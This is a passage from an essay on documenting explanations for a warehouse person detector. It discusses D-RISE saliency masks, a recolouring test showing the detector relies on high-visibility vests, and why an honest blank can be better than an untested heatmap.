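| Unknowns | We have not tested images taken at night. The masks are too coarse to explain detections of people less than about 40 pixels wide. The detector may use other shortcuts. |
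| Access | Auditors can query the detector and get its unfiltered candidates. We do not share the weights. |

The settings allow someone else to repeat the work. They omit D-RISE's comparison of class probabilities, which would always equal 1 for a detector with a single class. The two sets of masks require 3 million detector runs, which would take about 12 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Petsiuk and colleagues measured for YOLOv3.

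The most useful part of the entry is the finding about vests. The operators of a warehouse that admits visitors without vests now know that they should provide vests or test the detector on people without them. The heatmaps only suggested that the vests mattered. The developers then tested this by recolouring the vests, so their result doesn't depend on whether the heatmaps are faithful.

Trousers are an imperfect comparison, because the detector may rely on people's torsos more than their legs, whatever they are wearing. Recolouring ordinary jackets would be a better one. A reader can notice this weakness and ask for the extra test because the entry describes what the developers changed.

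An entry like this takes more work than most documentation. Liang and colleagues report that writing a detailed model card took 40 minutes on average, and the UK guidance estimates three to five hours for a transparency record. A small team with a low-risk detector could reasonably stop at the three-sentence version. The longer entry would also need new tests after any retraining, since the retrained detector might rely on something else.

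### When a blank is better than a heatmap

The forklift developers could instead have replaced "no explanations" with one heatmap showing a bright patch on a worker's chest. Readers would not know how many heatmaps the developers had looked at before choosing that one, or whether it would change with new masks. Unlike "no explanations", the heatmap might also falsely reassure them that the detector recognises people in a sensible way, when the bright patch was a sign of its reliance on vests.

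In the checklist that Fanelli and colleagues used, a study gets credit for reporting an explanation method, whatever the method showed. If journals rewarded this item, authors could satisfy it by adding a heatmap to every paper, and readers might learn nothing new about the models. Under a better item, a study would get credit for reporting what its authors changed in the images to test the explanation, and how often the detections changed as a result.

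Developers who can always leave the field blank have little reason to investigate, and nobody would then discover the problem with the vests. This is the main objection to accepting blanks, and it is a good reason to require tests for detectors that protect people, but it doesn't justify publishing untested heatmaps. The forklift developers could report the recolouring results without showing a heatmap. If they had made heatmaps but not tested them, they could say so and leave the heatmaps out.
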